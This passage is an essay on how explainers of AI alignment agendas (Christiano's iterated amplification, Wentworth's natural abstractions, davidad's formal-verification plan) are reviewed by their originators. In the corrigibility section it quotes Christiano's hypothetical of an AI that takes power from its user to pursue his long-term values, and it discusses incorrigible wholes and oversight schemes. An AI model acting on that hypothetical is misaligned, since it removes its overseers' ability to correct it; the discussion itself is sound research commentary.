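A critic needs this information more than most readers. A curious reader of an inaccurate FAQ comes away with a wrong idea, which they may correct later. A critic who rebuts it has refuted a position that perhaps nobody holds, and Christiano's supporters can dismiss the rebuttal by saying that he never thought that. Suppose a careful reply takes 12 hours and there is a one in three chance that the FAQ misstates the claim under attack. Each critic who tries should then expect to waste four hours on average. Once Christiano has read the text, he can spare them all this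 risk by writing a few lines.

The note also makes it harder for Christiano to disown the FAQ's main claims, though he could still say that he would have put a point differently. Zhu reported the endorsement on Christiano's behalf, but Christiano was answering comments on the same page and could have contradicted it there.

Yudkowsky's argument with Christiano remained difficult after that. In the same thread, Christiano said that one section of Yudkowsky's case seemed to respond to a misreading of his proposal. A reader following the exchange thought that most of the progress came from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations, which was bound to be slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. The reader asked why the two didn't spend a weekend together working out where they differed. Another reader answered that a private meeting might be more efficient,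 but that nobody else would learn from it.

Zhu's note doesn't identify the small points that Christiano would have expressed differently, so a reader can't tell whether a particular sentence is one of them. The endorsement also covers passages that Zhu labels as his own argument, and an answer in which he admits that he is still confused about HCH. Presumably Christiano accepted only that Zhu had described the views fairly as far as Zhu understood them.

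Zhu fixed the serious errors before publication, as nearly any writer would, and did not list them. If a careful writer made these mistakes after many conversations with the originator, other people probably make them too, so a list would have helped the next writer.

### Eighteen comments on part of a draft

Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* came out of a 2019 summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Nguyen meant to restructure and correct the draft but didn't get to it for a year, and published it in August 2020 with the mistakes left in and without adding anything released since September 2019. Christiano had read the first third to a half. Nguyen inserted his comments word for word beside the passages they concern, apologised that this made the text harder to read, and warned that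 his review didn't mean he endorsed any of it, least of all the part he hadn't read.

The draft suited this kind of review because Nguyen had tried to be "wrong rather than vague", so that mistakes and disagreements would be easy to find. For example, Nguyen wrote that the process could take anything from seconds to millennia, and Christiano replied that it runs alongside ordinary machine-learning training and takes exactly as long as the training does. The drawback is that Nguyen's sentences often sound more certain than Nguyen was, including the ones that nobody corrected.

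There are 18 labelled comments, or 19 if the one that answers two numbered points counts as two. They can be sorted by what was wrong with the passage each one addresses.

| Kind | Comments | Nguyen's draft | Christiano's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 7 | The design ensures that the AI makes no catastrophic mistakes | It is meant to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions |
| Overstatement | 4 | The AI improves until it is the strongest possible | It gets as good as the available data, computing power and current methods allow |
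| Emphasis | 5 | An AI that finds better amplification and distillation steps is "recursively self-improving" | True, but so is one that builds new computers, and this kind isn't special |
| Wording | 2 | A system that repeats the two steps on itself is "self-improving" | Accurate, but people in AI safety use the term differently |

The errors include two about self-play, one about timing, and one about whether an AI has to carry out the amplification and distillation steps. Another is about whose approval the AI seeks. Nguyen had written that the AI takes actions the user would approve of. Christiano answered that the judge is an overseer made up of a person and AIs together, because a person alone "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all". A reader of the uncorrected draft could reasonably have rejected the agenda because users can't judge a superhuman AI. The remaining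 error, about corrigibility, is explained below.

Three of the four overstatements credited the agenda with too much. Christiano wanted it made clear that he was working on one part of the safety problem, and that even an aligned AI could contribute to a catastrophe. He also declined credit for the argument that alternating amplification and distillation can produce powerful systems, because he thought other people "already had this covered". The fourth was a definition of amplification and distillation that fit almost anything, and Christiano said he didn't mean to define something so general that it would apply outside machine learning.

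In most of his comments on emphasis, Christiano accepted what Nguyen wrote and added what he thought mattered more. Nguyen discussed whether the agenda would lead to one all-purpose AI or to many specialised ones. Christiano expected many, but said his success didn't depend on it, and that the aligned AIs should look like the unaligned ones people would have trained anyway. When Nguyen wrote that an AI with good intentions and poor judgement might still cause a catastrophe, Christiano added that this also depends on where people use it, as it would with a well-intentioned human assistant.

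Some of these classifications are debatable. Christiano called the passage about an AI carrying out the steps only "a bit confusing", but it counts as an error here because he then said that the steps are programs that need no AI to run them. He never uses the word "wrong" in the 18 comments. A writer should treat an originator's polite "this isn't quite how I think about it" as a correction.

Originators' comments can contain slips too. Nguyen had asked how powerful the method can get before asking whether it is safe, and Christiano suggested the reverse order. His printed reason is that a version of the loop that simply optimises a reward wouldn't be limited in power, "but it will be safe". He almost certainly meant that it won't be safe, or there would be no reason to put safety first. Nguyen was right not to change Christiano's words silently, but a short query would have stopped a beginner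 from learning the opposite of what Christiano meant.

### A claim he "may well have said"

The most instructive comment is about how corrigibility relates to intent alignment (trying to do what people want). Nguyen wrote that Christiano had an intuition in April 2018 that a corrigible AI must be intent aligned, but an intent-aligned AI need not be corrigible. Christiano replied to the first part, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)."

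Below the sentence, Nguyen quotes a passage in which Christiano imagines an AI that pursues his long-term values and takes power from him in the short term to pursue them better. Christiano calls this AI aligned but not corrigible. The quotation supports the second part of Nguyen's sentence but is irrelevant to the first, which Christiano rejected. Nguyen may have found the first part elsewhere or inferred it, and Christiano evidently couldn't tell which.

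If he had said it, a fact-checker with access to all his posts would have found the statement and approved the sentence. The account would then have matched the record but misstated what he believed when he read it. His use of "narrow" was a different case, because there Dai's quotation persuaded him that he had misremembered. Here he knew that he disagreed with the claim without needing to remember what he had said. A writer who shows an originator a claim should therefore ask separately whether they said it and whether they still think it.

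Christiano added that the implication wasn't very important in either direction and could probably go. He thought three other things mattered:

1. If he wants his AI to be corrigible, an intent-aligned AI will try to be corrigible.
2. If being corrigible is easy, the AI will probably succeed.
3. Corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

This reverses the direction of the argument. Readers of Nguyen's sentence would think that developers should aim for corrigibility and would get intent alignment with it. In Christiano's version, developers start from an AI that is trying to do what people want, and corrigibility follows if people want it and it is easy to achieve. A critic would look for different weaknesses in each version. They might challenge the first by describing an AI that accepts correction but has bad aims, and the second by asking whether corrigibility is really easy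 to achieve or what happens when the user doesn't want it.

Nguyen left both the claim and the comment in, and a reader then asked what a corrigible AI that wasn't intent aligned would look like. One commenter described a person who trusts an assistant and would rather it acted on its own best guesses, perhaps so that other people can predict what it will do. An assistant that knows this can't be both corrigible and intent aligned, because insisting on staying open to correction would go against what the person wants. Another commenter gave the example of a character in a novel who splits off part of their own mind to pursue victory. The part misunderstands the character's goals but lets itself be deleted. Somebody objected that this part was still trying to do the right thing, which is all that Christiano's definition of alignment requires.

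If Nguyen had cut the passage as advised, the account would have been shorter and probably easier to follow. But the reader would have had no reason to ask the question, and might have gone on believing that corrigibility implies alignment.

### Why readers liked the mistakes left in

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had given Nguyen feedback, found the annotated version more useful than a corrected one would have been. He thought the misunderstandings were probably common, and that seeing Nguyen's original beliefs next to Christiano's corrections made them easy to identify. The moderator who chose the post for the forum's recommended reading agreed, and said the contrast had helped in finding the right interpretation more than either text would have alone.

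They are plausibly right about why it helps. Suppose a reader believes that Christiano's agenda is meant to stop AIs from making terrible mistakes, and then reads a corrected text explaining that it aims at intent alignment. The reader can agree with every word and keep the mistaken belief, because nothing in the text openly contradicts it. In the draft, Nguyen states the mistaken belief plainly, and Christiano says in the next line that it isn't true.

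But Shah already knew the agenda well, and the moderator had chosen to read a long post carefully. Nguyen was writing for people at every technical level and expected those who knew least to benefit most. These readers are also the most likely to remember the mistaken claim and forget the comment. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats on beginners, and the praise reflects only what two people found useful. A writer who wants both advantages could put the corrected statement in the main text and the original mistake, with the originator's comment, in a note beside it.

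### What happened after the last comment

Christiano's last comment comes just before Nguyen explains AlphaGo Zero. In the comments on the post, Nguyen told readers that Christiano had stopped reading at his last comment, and warned them not to take the rest at face value. The rest includes the explanation of HCH, all the mechanisms that are supposed to keep the AI safe, and the ways the agenda could fail.

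One mechanism is reliability amplification. Nguyen imagines Kim, who is very unlikely to steal for fun in any given year but will probably do it at some point in 10,000 years. The remedy is to make two copies of Kim and allow a theft only if a majority of the three approve. If each approves independently with probability 0.01, then the chance that at least two approve is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

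or about 3 in 10,000, down from 1 in 100. The calculation depends on the copies failing independently, and Nguyen accepts in a footnote that their decisions can't be perfectly correlated. If Kim would always steal when asked by a crush, and the crush asks all three, then voting is no help. Nguyen explains that a second mechanism, security amplification, deals with such cases by giving each part of the system so little information that a corrupting message is unlikely to get through. All of this is clear and may well be what Christiano has in mind, but he hadn't reviewed any of it.

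Nguyen printed Christiano's earlier corrections without revising the text, so readers have to remember them and apply them to this half themselves. Christiano had limited the definition of amplification and distillation to machine learning, but soon after his last comment Nguyen illustrates the terms with someone imitating a karate master and someone inventing dance moves. Christiano had said that the agenda isn't intended to prevent catastrophic mistakes, but a later heading is about how to prevent them during amplification. He had also said that the two steps don't need an AI to perform them, but Nguyen later writes that a competitive system will probably have to perform them on itself.

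Readers then raised new doubts about this half that Nguyen couldn't settle. One questioned the claim that HCH doesn't depend on how difficult a task the person at the top could solve alone. Nguyen answered that it depends on the person's way of reasoning, since other copies can make up for a lack of time or memory, but added that this answer might not make sense because of a misunderstanding. Another reader thought Nguyen was wrong to describe distillation as the step that saves computation. This reader thought amplification saves it too, because an AI learns faster from the amplified team than it would by imitating people alone, but wasn't fully sure and was partly hoping for confirmation.

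A writer can lessen this problem by choosing which parts the originator reads first, even if the public will read them in a different order. Nguyen's draft begins with aims and definitions, as a document for beginners should, so these received all the attention. For this agenda, it would have made sense to send Christiano the account of how safety is preserved before the description of what success would look like.

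### Surveys of many agendas

Someone who explains 70 agendas at once can't expect each originator to write 18 comments. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in an annual series meant to cover the whole technical field. Its writers say they specialize in almost none of it and spent only about two hours on each entry. At that rate, 70 entries take 140 hours, while Nguyen's four weeks on one agenda come to 160 hours if they were ordinary working weeks.

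The series has grown from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team's *Methodology* page describes how they checked the latest edition. Ten friends who work in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. After editing it, the team asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review focused on their own areas of expertise. They also moved agendas that had produced nothing public during the year into separate lists, and in most cases asked people connected with the agenda whether the team had missed any work.

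This is a serious effort for a project of its size. But 50 requests could cover about 70 agendas only if some people reviewed several, and the team don't say how many replied. The acknowledgements name 34 people who helped with "expert feedback, literature sources, advice, or otherwise", including John Wentworth and infra-Bayesianism's originator, Vanessa Kosoy. Either might have checked the entry on their own agenda or suggested a paper for someone else's.

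The survey's entry on *Natural abstractions*, Wentworth's agenda, also has no note on whether he read it. The entry consists of a one-sentence summary, a sentence on how the work is supposed to make AI safe, some labels, four researchers' names and a list of publications. It spells the surname of Wentworth's co-author David Lorell in two ways, which suggests that nobody read the entry very closely. One label gives the agenda's target as the "worst case". This looks like Wentworth's own assumption, but according to *Methodology*, such labels are the survey team's best guesses, an explanation missing from the entry's own page.

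The clearest objection came from AE Studio, the group behind the "neglected approaches" agenda. A member commented that the three publications in its entry had correct links but titles that didn't match any real paper or post. The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which didn't seem to exist, and its web address was plainly a placeholder. The commenter thought a language model had invented them and the review process had missed it, and wondered how many other entries were affected. The commenter also supplied a list of the group's actual work.

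The survey team used language models to extract details from web pages, filter and sort links, and format the result. They say they gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. When asked in the comments how much of the post AI had written, they replied that they had written the review entirely themselves. That could be consistent with their use of models, since filling in a publication's title is extracting details rather than writing. An invented title is about the easiest mistake to catch, because anyone can follow the link. If one remained after review by ten general reviewers and requests to 50 specialists, a subtle misstatement of someone's reasons could easily have remained too.

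The team invite such corrections and promise to edit the post when someone reports a mistake. This is sensible when there are too many originators to wait for, but it works best for groups that notice their entry and care enough to reply. Few people will report a sentence that is slightly unfair to them. Another commenter made a milder and probably more common complaint, suggesting a post that seemed to belong under one of the agendas.

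Some entries have no originator who could review them. The largest area in Arb Research's survey is "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models by training on their outputs. Arb thinks it occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff and calls it leaderless. The survey explains why it might work with a list of assumptions, including that progress will be smooth and that models don't develop hidden goals of their own. The list is in quotation marks but attributed to no one, and many of the 500 would probably reject at least one of the assumptions. OpenAI is a similar case. The survey lists no public alignment agenda for it, only one researcher's personal views, so if he endorsed an explainer, he would be speaking only for himself.

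The survey team now groups work more by type of solution and less by the person behind it. That probably describes the field better as it grows, but it makes sign-off harder, because a category of solutions has no originator. A writer can instead ask several people who do the work and report where they disagree.

### What review costs

Most of the burden of a review falls on the originator, because it takes time from the research that other people want explained. Annotating takes less time than endorsing because the originator reads the explanation only once, while an originator who asks for corrections before endorsing it has to check that the writer made them. For a survey entry of a few sentences, one email asking "Is this what you think, and is anything important missing?" would probably be enough, and the writer could publish the answer.

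Review may also make a writer too deferential. Christiano twice said a passage was probably fine to cut. Nguyen kept both, but a writer hoping for an endorsement would have been tempted to remove them, along with anything else that might put the endorsement at risk. Nguyen's account ends by reporting several objections to the agenda, including Yudkowsky's argument that if a tree of ordinary people were clever enough to be useful, the cleverness would have to come from how they interact, and this might produce an incorrigible whole from corrigible parts. An originator should be able to correct how a writer describes the agenda without having a say in which criticisms appear. It helps to ask for endorsement of the description only, or to let the originator respond in public, as Wentworth did when others explained and criticised his work.

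Readers can be deferential too, especially towards an endorsed text. They may give an argument more credit than it deserves because they assume it comes from the originator. They seem most likely to do this with Zhu's two-billion-year argument.

Readers can most easily mistake an originator's view of the passages left without comment. In the part that Christiano reviewed, Nguyen writes that the AI won't take actions the user opposes, even if the user would approve of them ten years later, because "the user always knows better than the AI". Christiano commented on the passages immediately before and after this one, but not on this one. Nguyen's claim is hard to reconcile with what Christiano had told Dai about preferences-on-reflection, or with Christiano's own comment, just before the claim, about what an unaided person can understand. He may have read the sentence charitably, missed it,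 or decided that he had commented enough on that page. A reader who took his silence for agreement would have concluded that he believes something close to the opposite of what he had told Dai.

A writer can prevent most of these misunderstandings with a short note at the top of the explainer stating who read which version, how far they got, what they were asked to check and whether their corrections appear in the text. For Nguyen's account, the note might be: "Paul Christiano read the draft as far as the section on AlphaGo Zero. His comments appear where he made them, and I have not revised the text to match. Where he made no comment, please don't assume that he agrees."

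## Restating a mathematical agenda and criticising it: natural abstractions

Some explainers do carry such a note. The one in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, begins "We're not John Wentworth." The three add that they confirmed their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft. Wentworth's agenda relies on theorems, so they could also test their understanding by writing out the proofs. They then criticised the agenda in the same document, whereas Nguyen and Zhu had mostly left criticism to others.

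### Why different minds might summarise the world alike

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, that very different minds in the same world would settle on similar summaries of it. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction. For example, an engineer can describe a computer chip by the voltages at various points, ignoring the electrons, or more abstractly as an idealised logical circuit, ignoring the voltages too. If AIs form the same abstractions as people, researchers have a better chance of finding human concepts inside an AI, and perhaps of directing it towards what people value.

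The main reason to expect agreement is that most details never matter to anything far away. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each hair moves, because noise soon erases any effect the hairs might have had. Other animals that deal with cats will find the same few facts useful.

Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions are made from redundant information, meaning information that many separate parts of a system each contain. The temperature of a gas is an example. If a sealed box of gas has settled to an even temperature, a thermometer gives the same reading in any chunk of it, but nobody can work out the velocity of a molecule in one chunk by examining another some distance away.

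### Nine claims instead of one

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that people were conflating two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical description of what those abstractions are. Minds could learn similar abstractions even if Wentworth's description of them were wrong, so evidence for one hypothesis is not automatically evidence for the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner divided the subject into nine parts instead of Wentworth's three and examined the support for each.

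| Claim | In plain words | Support in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The world allows small summaries that work well | Uncontroversial in some form |
| 1a | Most minds learn parts of one fairly small stock of information | No theorem |
| 1b | The stock divides into roughly discrete abstractions | No theorem |
| 1c | General-purpose minds can learn all of them | No theorem |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use them | No theorem, and mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same features |
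| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Suggestive results, some only sketched |
| 2b | Particular definitions capture redundancy exactly | Wentworth was less confident of this than of most of the others |
| 2c | Most information is not redundant | No theorem |
| 2d | This is because interactions are local, noisy and chaotic | An intuitive argument |

Claim 1b shows why separating the claims was worthwhile. Any small patch of a turning gear reveals both how fast the gear is rotating and how hot it is, so both quantities are redundant. Any mixture of them, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature, is also redundant, but nobody thinks in terms of such mixtures. Claim 2a doesn't rule them out, so the agenda also needs 1b. The mathematics did not yet support 1b, because Wentworth's definitions picked out all the redundant information without dividing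 it into separate concepts.

### Proving the Telephone theorem

Wentworth had mostly published proof sketches. In one post he left the subtleties unresolved, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", which is consistent with his call for distillers. Chan and Lang were the first to write out full proofs of his two main theorems, about a year and a half after the theorems became public.

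Chan took the Telephone theorem, which resembles the children's game of passing a whispered message down a line. Let

M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …

be a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before it. Write P(M₁ | Mₙ) for what someone who sees only stage n should believe about the start. According to the theorem, these beliefs settle down as n grows. The idea of the proof is that each step can only lose information about M₁. The total can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Writing it out properly meant specifying what a sketch can skip, such as which kinds of variable it covers and in what sense the beliefs converge.

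Suppose the first player whispers one of two equally likely words, and each whisper has a 10 per cent chance of turning it into the other. The second player has the right word 90 per cent of the time and the third 82 per cent. After ten whispers accuracy is about 55 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 50, where the message is lost. The theorem also covers players who become more careful. If the error rate starts at 10 per cent and falls tenfold with each whisper, accuracy goes from 90 to 89.2 to 89.12 per cent and settles at about 89.11.

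The theorem does not establish that the surviving information is small. If every player passed on a thousand-page book without a mistake, the theorem would still hold and the "summary" would be the whole book. Yet Wentworth sometimes cited it as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, one that takes few numbers to describe. Chan and his co-authors suggest in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that Wentworth's notation made this easier to believe. He wrote the belief P(M₁ | Mₙ) as an unexplained function fₙ(Mₙ), which looks like something short and meaningful.

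Information can also survive without exact agreement between neighbours. Wentworth wrote in a project update that information can be perfectly conserved only when it is carried by quantities "exactly equal" in two parts of the system. The careful players are a counterexample to the natural reading of this claim. Their accuracies always differ slightly, so no two neighbours ever hold exactly the same belief about the first word, yet much of the message survives forever. Wentworth knew this and gave it a section in his original post, but he left it out of his later summary. A writer who trusted the summary because it came from the originator would have repeated the mistake.

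The theorem also gives no result for any particular distance. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise before it reaches another galaxy. Most abstractions people use matter only over a limited distance like this, so a result about infinitely long chains doesn't identify them.

### A theorem that starts from the summary

Lang proved the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem but left some technical conditions to be clarified. The theorem applies to large systems whose parts have few direct connections, when a short summary of the data contains all the information in the data about the system's underlying parameters. For 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is such a summary. Apart from a limited set of exceptions, the probabilities in these systems take a convenient form called the exponential family, which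 includes the bell curve.

Wentworth had hoped to apply this to redundant information, which would have made natural abstractions much easier to compute, and in 2022 he mentioned having a proof. When his explainers asked about it, he told them that the proof was wrong, that he thought the whole statement was 80 per cent likely to be false, and that a proof sketch in his post on redundant information was also incorrect. They got these corrections by talking to him, and a writer working only from his posts would have presented a doubtful conjecture as a forthcoming result. They also noted that they were still unsure they understood his view on whether an abstraction is a quantity computed from the world or a hidden variable that the quantity estimates.

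### What Wentworth accepted and what he disputed

Wentworth answered the criticisms one by one under the post. He fully accepted that his results ignored how a mind encodes its information. His critics' example was a one-way function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to reverse. In information theory, the scrambled message contains all the information in the original. Two AIs could therefore have "the same" abstraction by Wentworth's measure while neither could use the other's version. He said this problem had been his main work for the past month. He also agreed with the criticism about infinite limits.

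Wentworth conceded that he had overclaimed in one place. After the Telephone theorem, he had written that the existence of low-dimensional summaries at a distance was "now basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet addressed their dimension. The critics pointed out that low dimension was the entire claim. Wentworth replied that he had been a bit overexcited. He had assumed from intuitions in physics that exact constraints implied few dimensions, and he now thought this was arguably untrue in general.

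Wentworth did not accept that his definitions depend too much on how one divides the world into variables. A simplified version of his critics' example has two particles that are always both at +1 or both at −1. One can work out either position from the other, so the position is redundant. But one can also describe the system by the particles' average position, which is +1 or −1, and the difference between them, which is always 0. Knowing the difference doesn't help one work out the average, so the redundancy has vanished. Wentworth answered that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that the choices remaining within each small region don't matter. The exchange ended with one of the three critics tentatively sceptical, because physicists quite reasonably describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their distances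 from it.

The critics and Wentworth also disagreed about method. The critics wanted more precision and were worried that no major experiments had appeared, though on three occasions in 2021 Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running some soon. He answered that he adds formality only once he knows the right formal setting, and that he was trying to find the truth quickly before making it easy to defend. The critic who replied had not realised from the posts that Wentworth saw his proof sketches this way, and had got the impression from most of his writing that a large part of the theoretical work was finished. Even after several conversations and a shared draft, the critics had the theorems right but had misjudged how provisional Wentworth thought they were.

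### Soares's review

Later in March 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI published a harsher review of the same work. He had found a similar idea appealing and had questioned Wentworth for much of a plane journey that took about 36 hours because of delays. He admired Wentworth's ambition and intuitions but found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming".

Soares focused on a theorem about resampling, which means repeatedly picking a variable at random, discarding its value and drawing a new one that fits all the others. Any information that survives must have been stored in more than one place. Soares wanted to know what the theorem implied about an everyday abstraction such as "window". Wentworth told him that it needs infinitely many variables, and Soares constructed a case in which the infinite result wasn't the limit of the finite ones. Because there are only finitely many windows, he thought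 the theorem didn't work as it stood, though it might be possible to repair it.

Soares's objection to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem went further than Lang's account of it. Soares wanted to understand why the world so often allows short summaries, but the theorem assumes that such a summary exists. Wentworth agreed that this was a great big gap and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

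Soares said that his review was unfinished and that the explainer by Chan, Lang and Jenner was better overall. His review is a less useful account of the agenda because he mixed his own version of the idea with Wentworth's and gave up on part of the mathematics. But he had a good way of exposing errors, which was to reduce a grand claim to its smallest case. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. Soares reduced this to two traders. Alice refuses a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob refuses the reverse. Taking both deals would leave each of them $2 better off, so two capable traders would find a way to accept them. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, after more abstract versions of the objection had failed to persuade him.

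One commenter did not think Wentworth had oversold his results. They had asked him about his progress every month or two and had always heard that the mathematics was not yet robust, so they did not feel misled, but they granted that someone who knew only the posts might. Wentworth added that his discussions with Soares took place when his estimate of how widely his results applied was at a peak. The written material on this agenda did not convey how much weight to put on each theorem.

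### Does criticism make an explainer less faithful?

Criticising the agenda seems to have made Chan, Lang and Jenner's account of it more accurate, although critics are often tempted to describe the version that is easiest to attack. To argue that a theorem doesn't support a claim, they had to state both exactly, and Wentworth's readers needed to know how the two differed. Wentworth also replied publicly to the objections, which he might not have done for a friendly summary. It helped that they said which sections described his views and kept their own for the last.

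Combining the explanation with criticism had drawbacks. One of the three later wrote that Wentworth had seemed to accept most of the list of claims, but regretted that they hadn't conveyed their overall feeling about the agenda. They and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, although this author still found his writing "wildly more optimistic" than their own view. A long list of specific objections, many of which the originator accepts, can hide a large disagreement about whether the work is promising. Criticism also goes out of date. Readers adopted the explainer as their standard introduction, so newcomers still learn Wentworth's ideas together with the faults they had in March 2023.

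### Natural latents

By 2025 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had rebuilt the theory around natural latents. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly, like the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, the separate parts of the system tell you nothing more about one another.
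- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to determine the latent.

Suppose two notebooks each record one shared coin toss and one private toss. The shared toss is a natural latent because it accounts for everything the notebooks have in common, and anyone can read it off either of them. The complete contents of the first notebook would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody can learn the first notebook's private toss from the second.

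Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observations but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" direction has a short proof. Bob can use the whole of the first notebook as his latent, or the whole of the second. Alice's latent must be a function of his in either case, so each notebook determines it, as redundancy requires.

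The result also holds approximately. If a latent nearly satisfies the conditions, little uncertainty about it remains once Bob's latent is known. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing.

This makes several parts of the 2023 account outdated. The objection about infinite limits does not apply to the new theorem, which works for two notebooks. The explainers had found only rudimentary arguments about minimal latents (the smallest variables that satisfy mediation), but Wentworth and Lorell have since proved that any natural latent is minimal. A newcomer no longer needs to start with the Telephone theorem or Koopman–Pitman–Darmois.

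Other objections remain. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, which again requires a choice of variables. Their theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists but does not limit how hard that function is to compute, so the scrambled message is still a problem. Some systems have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem gives Alice a good reason to use it but does not show that real minds will, so the universality hypothesis still needs separate evidence.

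Even an up-to-date account can soon go out of date. The redundancy condition above is the strict, "deterministic" version of a looser, "stochastic" one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any system with a latent of the looser kind also has a comparably good one of the strict kind. They offered a bounty for a proof, spent most of four months on the problem and announced success in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They expected nearly all their later work on the subject to build on this result. They then rewrote an earlier paper, which they called "mediocre", using only the strict version, believing this lost no generality. According to a note added to the post that accompanied the new paper, the proof had a fatal flaw. They published a new proof in August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob never depended on the result, but the case for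 ignoring the looser version did, so an explainer should give the date on which each result was last known to hold.

### One sentence, several hypotheses

A later critic had trouble working out what the hypothesis was. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) quotes three versions of it. Chan, Lang and Jenner's short version is that "many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions". Wentworth's project introduction refers to a wide variety of cognitive architectures, and a third explainer says there "exist" abstractions on which a wide variety of systems should converge. The last version is much harder to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that some other abstraction is the natural one. The critic complained that when people were shown systems that had failed to converge, they would agree and then start talking about a different part of the hypothesis.

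The critic's best example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One program gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black four-by-four centre. Both programs have to be short, so neither can list every square. The first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre", although both observe the same grid in the same way. The critic argued that the hypothesis is close to trivial if minds need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals to converge on the same concepts.

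Wentworth replied that minds need not have similar goals and constraints, and that a failure to converge among minds with different ones would be a standard way to falsify his hypothesis. But he said the minds must live in much the same environment and be capable across a wide range of tasks, since weaker or narrower minds learn only some of the natural abstractions. He added that the hypothesis makes non-trivial predictions even about these minds, because the set of natural abstractions is discrete and so we should not find agents using a continuum of concepts.

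These are claims 1a, 1b and 1c in the 2023 explainer, including the one about discreteness that its authors thought people tended to leave out. The match is good evidence that they had understood Wentworth. However, the critic had quoted only the explainer's headline, which omits the conditions. After reading Wentworth's reply, the critic restated the hypothesis at some length and asked whether the restatement was right. Wentworth called it "all dead-on" up to the last sentence, which asked whether modelling the world without natural abstractions was practically impossible. He said it was possible but would take an enormous amount of computing power or data.

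## Explaining a design that has not been built: davidad's plan and infra-Bayesianism

The agenda of David Dalrymple, a software engineer and researcher known as "davidad", describes a machine nobody has built, so it gives a writer less to test than Wentworth's theorems do. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought it had too few public explanations, and in April 2023 they published their own, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. They worked from discussions with davidad, who proofread the text and wrote much of the annex, which they edited only lightly.

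### The plan, step by step

davidad wants an AI powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous one, and safe enough not to cause a catastrophe itself. He doesn't expect training on human feedback to make language models that safe, or expect researchers to work out what an arbitrary finished model is doing. Instead, people would describe the world and the outcomes to avoid in a formal language, and would use an AI only after proving that it avoids them. As Kolly and Segerie explain it, the work goes roughly as follows.

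1. **Model the world.** Language models close to human ability turn scientific knowledge into a formal model, which people check line by line. The model covers several scales. If a robot is in a room where someone is running a chemistry experiment, the model includes the chemistry, and otherwise it can usually ignore the molecules.
2. **Specify what to avoid.** Other language models help people express their wishes in the same formal language. They also look for situations that satisfy every stated wish and still leave people unhappy. Most of the wishes are prohibitions, such as not raising anybody's probability of dying.
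3. **Train the AI and prove things about it.** An AI learns by trial and error inside the world model. A model checker, a program that tests a system's possible behaviour against a formal requirement, then tries to prove limits on how often the AI will violate the specification. If several AIs pass, a formal bargaining procedure chooses between them on behalf of the people affected, and researchers look for faults by other means.
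4. **Use it under time limits.** The chosen AI trains and supervises narrower AIs that each do one task. Their rewards turn negative after a set time, perhaps a minute for a narrow AI and a week for the one in charge, which gives each of them a reason to stop.

The second step doesn't require a full account of human values. davidad compares this to protecting your hearing, which you can do without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He would write many of the prohibitions as boundaries that the AI mustn't cross, including the boundary around a person's body. He thinks an AI limited in this way could protect people from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

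The proof in the third step is about the model, so it is only as good as the model. Suppose a checker proves that an AI has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing some harm, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The most that anyone can then promise about the real world is a risk of at most

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.05095,

or about 5 per cent. Making the proof a hundred times stronger would hardly change this figure.

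### What readers made of the world model

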